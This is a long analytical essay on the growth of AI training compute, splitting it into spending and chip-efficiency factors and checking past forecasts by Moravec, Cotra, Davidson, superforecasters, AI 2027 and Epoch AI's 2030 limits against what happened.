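In Sevilla and colleagues' data, compute doubled every 3.7 months from AlexNet in 2012 to the end of 2017, and every 4.5 months from then until early 2022. Over the whole period it doubled only every 5.7 months, slower than in either part, because the line fitted to the later years starts at about a twentieth of the level where the earlier line ends. The drop is probably due to several game-playing systems that used very large amounts of compute and came out just before the split.

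Such choices would have mattered to someone forecasting from GPT-3 in mid-2020. In the data available then, training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the ten largest. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these rates gives largest training runs of about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25, falls between them.

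### How much of the growth comes from better chips

Epoch AI reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year and that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year. Under the identity, the product of these two growth factors should equal the growth factor of training compute. The table shows each factor's share of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

| Factor | Growth per year | OOM per year | Share of the product |
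|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent on the run | 3.5-fold | 0.54 | 76% |
| Operations per dollar | 1.49-fold | 0.17 | 24% |
| Product of the two | 5.2-fold | 0.72 | 100% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 5-fold | 0.70 | |

Better chips, the part that resembles Moore's law, thus account for about a quarter of the growth, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Over five years at these rates, better chips alone would multiply training compute by about 7, and higher spending alone by about 525.

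The three growth rates cover different years. The rate for training compute starts in 2020, the rate for performance per dollar uses sales from 2023 to 2025, and Epoch AI's summary doesn't give the years for costs. The 49% growth in performance per dollar also describes all AI chips sold, not just those in the largest training runs. Its 90% interval is 36% to 66%, which would put the share of training compute growth due to better chips between 19% and 31%.

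The match between 5.2 and 5 is also less reassuring than it looks. If Epoch AI still estimates costs as Cottier and colleagues did, it calculates both cost and compute from the same chip-hours. An error in the chip-hours would then push the cost and compute estimates in the same direction, so the product would still agree with the direct measurement.

Older figures fit less well. Costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023, and Cottier and colleagues took performance per dollar to be improving by 0.14 OOM, or 38%, a year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that compute grew 3.3-fold a year, about 0.1 OOM a year less than the 4.2-fold growth Epoch AI measured after 2018.

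The switch to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores could explain the gap. It added about 0.1 OOM a year over a decade, and the 38% trend excludes it because that trend covers only 32-bit speed. However, costs may also have grown faster than 2.4-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the cost of Google's own chips, and excluding those chips raises the rate to about 2.9-fold, which would close most of the gap by itself. Better chips could therefore account for anywhere from about a quarter to two-fifths of the growth in those years.

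### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI has also estimated the factors in the second form of the identity for the largest models since 2018. The shares below are calculated from the growth rates of the three main factors.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Duration of the run | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 27% |

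The product of the three rates is 3.6-fold growth a year, compared with 4.2-fold for training compute. This is partly because developers disclose different facts about different models, so each rate comes from a different set of models. When Epoch AI used only models for which it knew all three factors, the product of the factors grew 4.3-fold a year.

The share of peak speed that programs achieve may account for a little more of the growth. It rose by about 10% a year among the 22 models with an estimate, but the interval runs from no growth to 20%, and Epoch AI left this factor out of the breakdown. It can't grow for long, because a program that already reaches 40% of peak speed can gain at most another factor of 2.5.

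Speed per chip contributes 27% here, close to the 24% for operations per dollar, but the two are different quantities. A faster chip improves operations per dollar only to the extent that its speed rises more than its price, and AI chips have become much more expensive.

Longer runs also complicate the comparison, because a developer who trains for twice as long on the same machines gets twice the compute without buying anything. The run costs twice as much if cost is measured by the hardware's loss of value during the run, but the same if it is measured by purchase price. Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, though runs are unlikely to get much longer than nine months.

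### Supercomputers, chip sales and laboratory budgets

The machines that train AI models have grown more slowly than the training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Among systems that were in the world's top ten when they started up, performance grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

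Training compute has grown faster mostly because training runs have become longer. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.53 for longer runs and 1.1 for better use of the chips gives 4.2-fold growth a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for training compute over roughly the same period.

This trend, like the one in training runs, depends on the starting year. The leading system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and more than 50 times the performance of Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019. Comparing only these two gives growth of about 1.9-fold a year. Summit was well above the trend of its time, and so were other large scientific machines that Pilz and colleagues found from 2017 and 2018. They left the earlier years out of the regression because the data were too sparse. Their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, but it includes about half of the systems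 used for the 25 largest training runs.

Growth at the largest sites has since sped up. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A site's capacity is only an upper limit on the size of a training run there, because the owner may use much of the site to serve customers.

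Across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived and demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

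The total stock of AI computing power has grown faster than these sales, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI, though that period includes the surge of 2023. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow towards the same rate.

Dividing each growth rate by the growth of spending, or of performance per dollar, shows how the balance differs.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Spending | Operations per dollar | Share from operations per dollar |
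|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.49-fold | 24% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–early 2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold | 30% |
| AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.49-fold | 43% |

The spending figure for chip sales is 2.5 divided by 1.49, or about 1.68, but independent evidence supports it. Epoch AI reports that the large cloud companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year. Better chips matter more to the growth of the industry's total capacity than to the growth of the largest runs, because the developers of those runs have raised their budgets much faster than the industry as a whole.

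The laboratories' accounts also show spending rising rapidly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, and OpenAI cannot outgrow the world's stock indefinitely.

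Spending is an uncertain guide to compute when rental prices change. Both companies rent most of their chips, and by May 2026 the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year. A 30% rise cuts the number of operations a dollar buys by 23%. If the rise applied to every chip, it would reduce a normal year's gain in operations per dollar from 49% to about 15%.

Operations are also a poor measure of how many AI agents the world's chips can run. An agent produces its output one token at a time, and the chips must read the model's parameters from memory for each token, so memory and the links between chips often limit its speed more than arithmetic does. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year. The count of 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold in the same year, which is less than two-thirds as much growth on a logarithmic scale. The comparison covers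 only that year, and a change in the mix of chips sold could have made it unusual.

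## Past forecasts of AI compute and how they turned out

On a logarithmic scale, rising budgets have contributed about three times as much as better chips to the growth of training compute. Forecasts of training compute therefore need an assumption about spending as well as a hardware trend. The best-known forecasts differ most in their assumptions about spending, and their errors came partly from those assumptions and partly from assumptions about algorithms.

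### Moravec's brain-scale computers

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose formula Nordhaus used, needed only a hardware trend, because he was forecasting what one cheap computer could do. In a 1998 paper, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, he estimated the brain's power from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Computer vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes

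100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS.

A good personal computer of 1998 ran at about 500 MIPS, 200,000 times less than Moravec's estimate for the brain. Closing that gap would take 17.6 doublings, or about 26 years at 18 months per doubling. Moravec therefore predicted that cheap machines would reach brain scale in the 2020s. He also assumed that AI would keep pace with the hardware, because AI programs had tended to improve when researchers got faster computers.

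Moravec's hardware forecast came true if graphics chips count. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a 2022 graphics card with a list price of about $1,600, has a peak speed of 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, close to Moravec's 10^14 instructions a second. An ordinary desktop processor of that year ran a few hundred billion instructions a second, hundreds of times too slow, so Moravec's trend held only because buyers could switch to graphics chips.

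Ten years earlier, in the book *Mind Children*, Moravec had estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer that fast for about $5 million in 2003, and a $700 graphics card exceeded that speed in 2017. Moravec's later estimate was ten times higher, which delays the date by only five years if computing speed doubles every 18 months.

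Cheap brain-scale hardware did not lead to human-level AI, because training an AI takes far more computation than running it. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that developers need very big computers to train AIs that much smaller computers can run. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 nearly 8,000 years at full speed.

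### Lohn and Musser on the cost of training

By 2022 forecasters were extrapolating the compute used to train AI models. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, started from OpenAI's finding that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown 11.5-fold a year. They assumed that computation per dollar would double about every four years. For the trend to continue, the cost of the largest run would have to grow nearly tenfold a year, and it would exceed US gross domestic product in about 2026.

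A rough check gives a similar date. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and American GDP in the mid-2020s was above $25 trillion, between five and six million times as much. If the cost grew 9.7-fold a year, it would reach that level in just under seven years, by 2027.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would soon have to slow. They also cited the limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of splitting a very large training run across many processors without communication bottlenecks. They expected future progress to depend more on better algorithms and new applications.

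They were right that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. If it had done so since GPT-3, the largest training run in mid-2025 would have used about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. The largest run whose compute is known, Grok 4, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 130 times less. Growth had already slowed when they wrote, as Sevilla and colleagues showed in the same year.

But cost only slowed the growth to about fivefold a year. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known training run still grew 25-fold, as developers raised their spending on single runs from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions. An argument that exponential growth must end limits how long the present rate can last, but it doesn't give the rate that follows, which a forecaster in 2022 needed more.

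### Cotra's forecast of affordable compute

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much training compute this would require. She also forecast how much compute a developer could buy for the largest training run in each year for the rest of the century. This forecast can be judged separately from her estimate of the compute required.

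Cotra started with a price of about $1 an hour to rent a V100, Nvidia's main AI chip of the late 2010s. Her cost estimates for past training runs imply that a dollar bought about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP in practice.

The price of computation halved about every 3.5 years from 2008 to 2018, but it had fallen faster over several earlier decades, a period that spanned more than one change of hardware. Cotra thought the recent trend was more informative about the near future but too short to extrapolate over a period several times as long. A technical adviser told her that the A100, the V100's successor, fitted a halving time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5 years, and she settled on 2.5 years.

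In quotations from the report collected by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, Cotra expected a one-time gain of about sixfold within five to ten years as chips became more specialised for AI. Moving data accounted for 70 to 80% of a GPU's cost, so chips that moved less of it might cost a third as much. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would add another factor of two.

Cotra set a ceiling of about six orders of magnitude on the total fall in the price of computing power. Foreseeable improvements to silicon fall well short of that, and the rest was an allowance for unforeseen improvements and for different kinds of hardware, such as optical computers. She considered the price forecast reasonably solid until about 2040 and murky after that. Of all the numbers in her report, she called the hardware prices the "most likely to be knowably mistaken", since she had neither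 read the industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert.

Cotra started her spending forecast from AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft and took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. She guessed that companies had already secretly trained models two to eight times as large, for $2 million to $8 million. She expected the largest training run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million a year later and $1 billion in 2025. After that, she expected spending to double about every two and a half years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, roughly the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo projects, and then to grow with that economy at 3% a year.

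Multiplying the two forecasts gives the compute a developer could afford. With price and spending both on a 2.5-year doubling time from 2025,

affordable compute = 10^9 × 2^((t − 2025)/2.5) × 5.2 × 10^17 × 2^((t − 2025)/2.5)

where the first two terms are dollars and the last two are FLOP per dollar. Affordable compute then doubles every 15 months, or grows 1.7-fold a year. The table applies this simplified version of her forecast, with the spending limit set at 1% of American GDP.

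| Year | Largest run's cost | FLOP per dollar | Affordable training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 5 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | $4 billion | 2 × 10^18 | 8 × 10^27 |
| 2040 | $64 billion | 3 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^30 |
| 2050 | $510 billion (at the limit) | 5 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^32 |

The 2025 figure almost exactly matches the compute used to train Grok 4. The forecast was made five years earlier, when the largest language model had used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so its accuracy is remarkable, though partly due to luck.

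OpenAI paid about $1.80 per hour for each H100-equivalent in 2025. If its programs reached 40% of peak speed, a dollar bought about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, 1.5 times what Cotra expected. At that price, a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $600 million. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of early 2025, cost $400 million. Cotra's $1 billion was therefore too high by about a factor of two, which cancelled out her underestimate of how much computation a dollar would buy.

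Cotra's forecast halving time of 2.5 years is harder to check than her price for 2025. Computation per dollar rose from 1.3 × 10^17 to 8 × 10^17 FLOP in five years, which is a doubling every 1.9 years. But Cotra wrote in 2022 that she had started from the wrong price, because large companies paid a third to a half of the $1 an hour she had used. If the starting figure should have been 2.5 times higher, computation per dollar doubled only every 3.8 years. Her forecast lies between the two, and the actual doubling time can't be narrowed further from these data.

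### A tournament of superforecasters

Two years after Cotra's report, people with excellent forecasting records made much lower forecasts of the same quantities. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts on catastrophic risks and 80 superforecasters, people who had scored unusually well in earlier forecasting competitions. Three questions overlapped with Cotra's inputs:

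- the lowest price of a given computing speed on a widely used processor;
- the cost of computation in the largest AI experiment;
- the gain in training efficiency on a standard image-recognition task.

Hadshar compared the tournament's median answers with Cotra's numbers. The comparison is inexact because the tournament asked about the end of 2024 while Cotra's inputs are for 2025, and because Hadshar had to infer long-run doubling times from the superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050.

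The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run at the end of 2024 was below $50 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost roughly $50 million in 2022, so OpenAI had already exceeded the forecast, though nobody outside the company could have known the cost. Each superforecaster also gave a figure that they thought the cost had only a 5% chance of exceeding. The median of these figures was about $70 million, with a doubling time of more than six years afterwards. The actual cost was at least $400 million, so the superforecasters' median forecast was too low by a factor of eight or more, while Cotra's forecast was too high by a factor of about two.

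The superforecasters made their forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before Microsoft invested billions of dollars in the company in January 2023. But Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing power, and GPT-3 had come out in 2020, so an upper estimate of $70 million was hard to defend. The forecasters may have treated AI as an ordinary research field, where budgets rarely grow tenfold in a few years.

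Cotra and the superforecasters were both too pessimistic about price. In 2023 Epoch AI estimated that the best GPU supplied 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, well above what either had expected even for 2025. Much of that gap comes from a difference in accounting, because Cotra used rental prices and realistic speeds. The superforecasters expected slower long-run progress than she did. In their written comments, they mentioned physical limits, scarce materials, the growing difficulty of each improvement, and the possibility that designers would put more effort into memory than into arithmetic.

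These differences delay the forecast substantially. Cotra's own inputs give a 46% chance that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable by 2050. The superforecasters' inputs in the same model give a 35% chance by 2070 and a 60% chance by 2100. Slower growth in spending accounts for more of the delay than any other input.

### Davidson's effective compute

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy built on Cotra's and combined the inputs in one quantity, effective compute:

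effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" here means the efficiency of training algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the operations, software has doubled, and each operation counts as two of the old algorithm's.

Unlike Cotra, Davidson let AI progress affect its own inputs. In his model, useful AI systems attract investment and help with research, which produces better systems. He represented investors' reaction with a threshold called "wake-up". According to Astral Codex Ten, only a few investors willing to take risks pay for training runs before wake-up, while afterwards everyone sees the importance of AI and the available money rises sharply.

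The interactive version of Davidson's model has three default rates for spending before wake-up. The share of world output spent on computing grows 19% a year, the share of that computing used for training grows 55%, and world output grows 3%. The product is

1.19 × 1.55 × 1.03 = 1.9

so spending on training nearly doubles each year. Training can't take more than a tenth of the world's computing, however, and at these rates it gets there in about 2029. Growth in training compute then drops to about 25% a year unless wake-up has happened.

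Davidson was right that excitement about AI would bring in money, but the money came sooner than his threshold implies. In the model, wake-up happens when AI can do about 6% of all economic tasks and 20% of AI research tasks. In early 2025, John Crox, who updated the model, estimated that AI could do only 1 to 10% of AI research tasks. Yet buyers spent five times as much on AI chips in 2025 as in 2023.

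### Crox and Alexander check the growth rates

Crox's 2025 update replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's estimates. In February 2026, Alexander used it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, to explain why Cotra's dates now looked too late. He found that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, but ignored the growing length of training runs and badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, which was 200% a year rather than the 30% they forecast.

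Crox says that effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original model, while Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth. The inputs Crox lists confirm the lower figure for Davidson's model. Spending grows 1.9-fold a year, algorithms improve by about 25% a year, and hardware improves only slowly, which together give about 2.5-fold growth. Alexander also gives 3.6 as Epoch AI's figure for the growth of physical compute, and he seems to have repeated it for the older forecasts by mistake.

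| Growth per year | Davidson's original model | Epoch AI's figures in Crox | Epoch AI's figures in Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 1.9-fold | 4- to 5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithms | About 1.25-fold | 3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.5-fold | About 12-fold | 10.7-fold |

In Cotra's forecast, effective compute grows about fourfold a year until 2025, but only about 2.3-fold a year afterwards. These rates combine her assumptions about prices and algorithms with a spending path that more than doubles every year from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025.

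Epoch AI's data give two different rates of compute growth. Epoch AI now reports that compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is the top of Crox's range. Alexander's figure of 3.6-fold, the product of separately measured components, is well below that. Crox noticed a similar gap in 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that spending was growing 2.6-fold a year and hardware was improving by 35% a year. Those rates multiply to 3.5-fold, but Epoch AI's direct estimate was 4.6-fold. Over five years, growth of 3.6-fold a year multiplies compute by about 600, while fivefold growth multiplies it by about 3,100.

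The verdict on Davidson's model depends on which estimate of compute growth one uses. If compute grew 3.6-fold a year, the slow growth assumed for algorithms accounts for 58% of the shortfall in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute grew fivefold a year, algorithms account for 47%, and Davidson underestimated physical compute slightly more than algorithms. Either way, calling him "close on spending" is generous, because growth of 1.9-fold a year multiplies spending by 25 in five years, while growth of 2.6-fold multiplies it by almost 120.

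The criticism about run length is fair only for forecasts that count the purchase price of the machines. Cotra forecast rental spending, which already includes the cost of longer runs.

Alexander also attributes too much of the change in dates to faster growth. He writes that Davidson's model, recalculated with Epoch AI's numbers, puts human-level AI in 2030. In Crox's calculation, Epoch AI's growth rates alone move full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to around 2030, Crox also cut the effective compute required from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, based on his estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

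### Why Cotra's rate for algorithms was too low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, of OpenAI, retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They stopped training each model when it matched AlexNet, from 2012, and counted the training operations. The best 2019 model needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had improved at a similar pace, with solution time on fixed hardware halving every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

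Cotra then chose slower rates, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years depending on the biological comparison. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark but not on transformative AI, which nobody has built, so advances would have to carry over from other tasks. Transformative AI might also need separate progress in vision, language and movement. She said there was massive room for judgement and that some readers would adjust in the other direction.

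This adjustment worsened an existing error. A halving time of 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year, or a factor of 13 over five years. Over the same period, 30% a year gives a factor of 3.7 and 200% a year gives a factor of 243.

The remaining error came from the task used to measure algorithmic progress. Alexander cites later research in which the measured speed varied tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found the large efficiency gains for an easy task like matching a 2012 image classifier, but there were more left to find at the frontier.

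In computer chess, whether hardware or software looks more important depends on the playing strength used as the benchmark. The AI researcher Paul Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a modern chess engine. Matching Fritz would have taken about a fiftieth of the computing budget with modern algorithms, and less than a thousandth with modern hardware and the old program, which makes hardware look much more important. But if the benchmark is the playing strength of 2015, software looks more important, because almost no amount of hardware would bring the old program to that level.

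The threefold rate is uncertain for the same reason. Multiplying compute by an efficiency factor is meaningful only if new algorithms save about the same proportion of compute at every scale, and they may not. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, does better than older designs at large scale but worse at small scale, so its contribution depends on the scale at which it is measured. Some savings also come from tuning one model and don't carry over to the next. Alexander treats 200% a year as the true value when he judges Cotra's forecast, but the measurements don't support that much confidence. Her estimate was almost certainly too low, though. Even in the image-recognition data, efficiency improved faster than she assumed, and a 2022 study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that the compute required halved every nine months.

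### Does the forecast just assume Moore's law?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, a developer can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to simulate all of evolution, so the model's details about brains and evolution hardly matter.

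Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that it was useful for Cotra to calculate what follows from hers. He adds that human-level AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption that the law would continue didn't matter much.

The meteor is a poor comparison because it involves no rate to estimate, while Cotra's conclusion depends on how fast prices fall. In her inputs, higher spending and lower prices each multiply the affordable compute by 64 from 2025 to 2040. After about 2047, spending reaches its limit and grows only 3% a year, so nearly all further growth in physical compute has to come from cheaper computation. If prices had stopped falling in 2025, the affordable compute in 2050 would be a thousand times smaller.

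Cotra's median date was around 2050, so nostalgebraist had a good case against the forecast as she made it. Alexander is right about the years since, when AI compute grew mostly because budgets grew. If the date is instead around 2030, the price of computation would fall only about fourfold by then on Cotra's assumption, so whether it keeps falling until 2100 matters much less.

nostalgebraist also complained in passing that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, which turned out to be the better criticism. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the related point in 2022 that Cotra's model was overconfident because she had entered the halving times for price and algorithms as single values instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. A range wide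 enough to include the 16-month halving time in her main source would have raised that chance.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He saw Cotra's report as the latest in a line of such forecasts that began with Moravec. He argued that brains and computers use their resources so differently that the amount of computation in one is almost no guide to the amount needed in the other. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Similarly, an engineer couldn't have built a working aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920, and that change can't be expressed as a multiplier on the efficiency of 1900's engines.

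Defenders replied that computation deserves the central place because it has changed the most, growing by many orders of magnitude while the number of AI researchers has grown by only a few. They added that many advances in algorithms consist of finding ways to use new hardware, so they tend to follow it. Critics answered that no amount of extra computation would let the chatbots of the 1960s compete with GPT-3. One defender argued that this fits the compute-centred view, because each algorithm gains from more computation only within a certain range, and new algorithms mainly extend that range so that more computation keeps helping.

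Alexander wrote in 2026 that the shift Yudkowsky expected had not come. The main surprise was that around 2024, models began to gain a lot from more computation at the time of use, but he does not think this is a new paradigm. Yudkowsky had also argued that if the existing approach would only succeed in the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one before then. AI would therefore come sooner than Cotra's median, whether through the existing approach or a new one. Alexander accepts this part of the argument, and so far events are consistent with it.

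None of this affects the supply forecast, because the number of operations a developer can buy in 2030 depends on prices and budgets, however useful those operations turn out to be. Yudkowsky objects to predicting AI's abilities from the number of operations, which has much less evidence behind it.

### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 with a separate *Compute Forecast*, which does not rely on the scenario's claims about what AI will be able to do. The *Compute Forecast* estimates chip production from bottlenecks in the supply chain, whereas Cotra and Davidson had extended growth rates. It predicts that the world's stock of AI compute will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents.

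Growth in the first year was faster than forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and that 2.7 times as much was installed that year as in 2024. From a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025, the forecast rate gives 18 million by the end of the year, and tripling annually gives 23 million. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on the AI Futures Project's figures, puts current growth at around 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.4-fold. If that is right, growth is now close to the forecast rate, and 2025 was the end of a faster period.

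In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compares the pace of real progress with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. A score of 100% means progress was on schedule. The average across categories of prediction was 58 to 66%, while the average across the 15 individual predictions was 75%, with a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions are about compute, so averaging over individual predictions gives compute much more weight. The higher score is consistent with the finding that compute growth was mostly on pace.

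The largest training run may be an exception. The forecasters' best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they stress that they are very unsure because companies no longer publish such figures. The forecast was for a run of about 10^28 FLOP in late 2026, twenty times the size of Grok 4's. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, they would reach about half that size by then.

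The stock of chips can grow as forecast while the largest training run does not, because companies also use their chips for experiments and for serving customers. By Epoch AI's figures for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annual rate of spending on compute was about 100 times the estimated training cost of GPT-4.5. In 2020, Cotra could treat the largest run as a measure of what developers could afford, because the final run was a natural place to spend the money. A forecaster who does the same now also has to predict how companies will split their budgets.

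The AI Futures Project prefers the lower overall score because it considers compute less central to the pace of AI progress than the other categories. Most of its uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive is about what a given amount of compute can do, which the compute forecast doesn't cover.

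## Projecting AI compute to 2030 and beyond

If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year from the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4 in 2025, the largest run in mid-2030 will use about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, over 3,000 times as much. Forecasters can't tell from the growth rate whether there will be enough electricity, chips or money for such a run, so they now extend the trend and then compare it with ceilings calculated by adding up the inputs a run needs.

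### Four ceilings on a training run in 2030

The best-known projection of AI training compute to 2030 is Epoch AI's 2024 study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* It estimated the largest training run possible in 2030, given the likely supply of power, chips and data and the delays in communication between chips. Epoch AI estimated at the time that training compute was growing fourfold a year, which would lead to a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030.

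For power, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s in 2024. With its share of cooling, networking and other equipment, each H100 drew about 1,700 watts, so the whole cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double that again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

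27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 6 GW

To estimate how much power would be available for a single training run, Epoch AI projected that American data centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. If the largest company held a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 GW. After allowing for uncertainty, Epoch AI gave a range of 2 to 45 GW.

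A single campus would probably have only 1 to 5 GW, so a larger run would have to use several sites. The sites would have to exchange updates to the model after each batch of training data. Over an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, the speed of light in glass adds a delay of about 0.11 seconds to each exchange. That still allows 240 million updates in 300 days, more than a run of this size needs. Sending the updates also takes time, but companies can shorten it by laying more fibre, for a small fraction of what the chips cost.

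Chip production depended more on producing high-bandwidth memory and packaging it with the processor than on making the silicon. Epoch AI expected memory production and packaging capacity each to grow by 30 to 100% a year. It then subtracted the chips that other laboratories would own and those needed to serve customers, which left a median estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run.

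The data ceiling follows from the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. According to a common guideline, the Chinchilla scaling law, a developer gets the most from a given amount of compute by using about 20 tokens for each parameter. With D tokens, the model then has D/20 parameters, and training takes

6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of roughly 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Images, video and repeated passes through the same data allow larger runs. Models can also generate training data for other models, but Epoch AI guessed that generating it would double the compute a run needs, and left such data out of its estimate.

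The last limit on training runs is that some steps must happen in sequence. A model processes data layer by layer, and it must finish one batch before it starts the next. Epoch AI calculated that if each layer takes at least 120 microseconds and a batch holds 60 million tokens, the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Slower links between servers would lower this limit, and larger batches would raise it.

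| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | 290–440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

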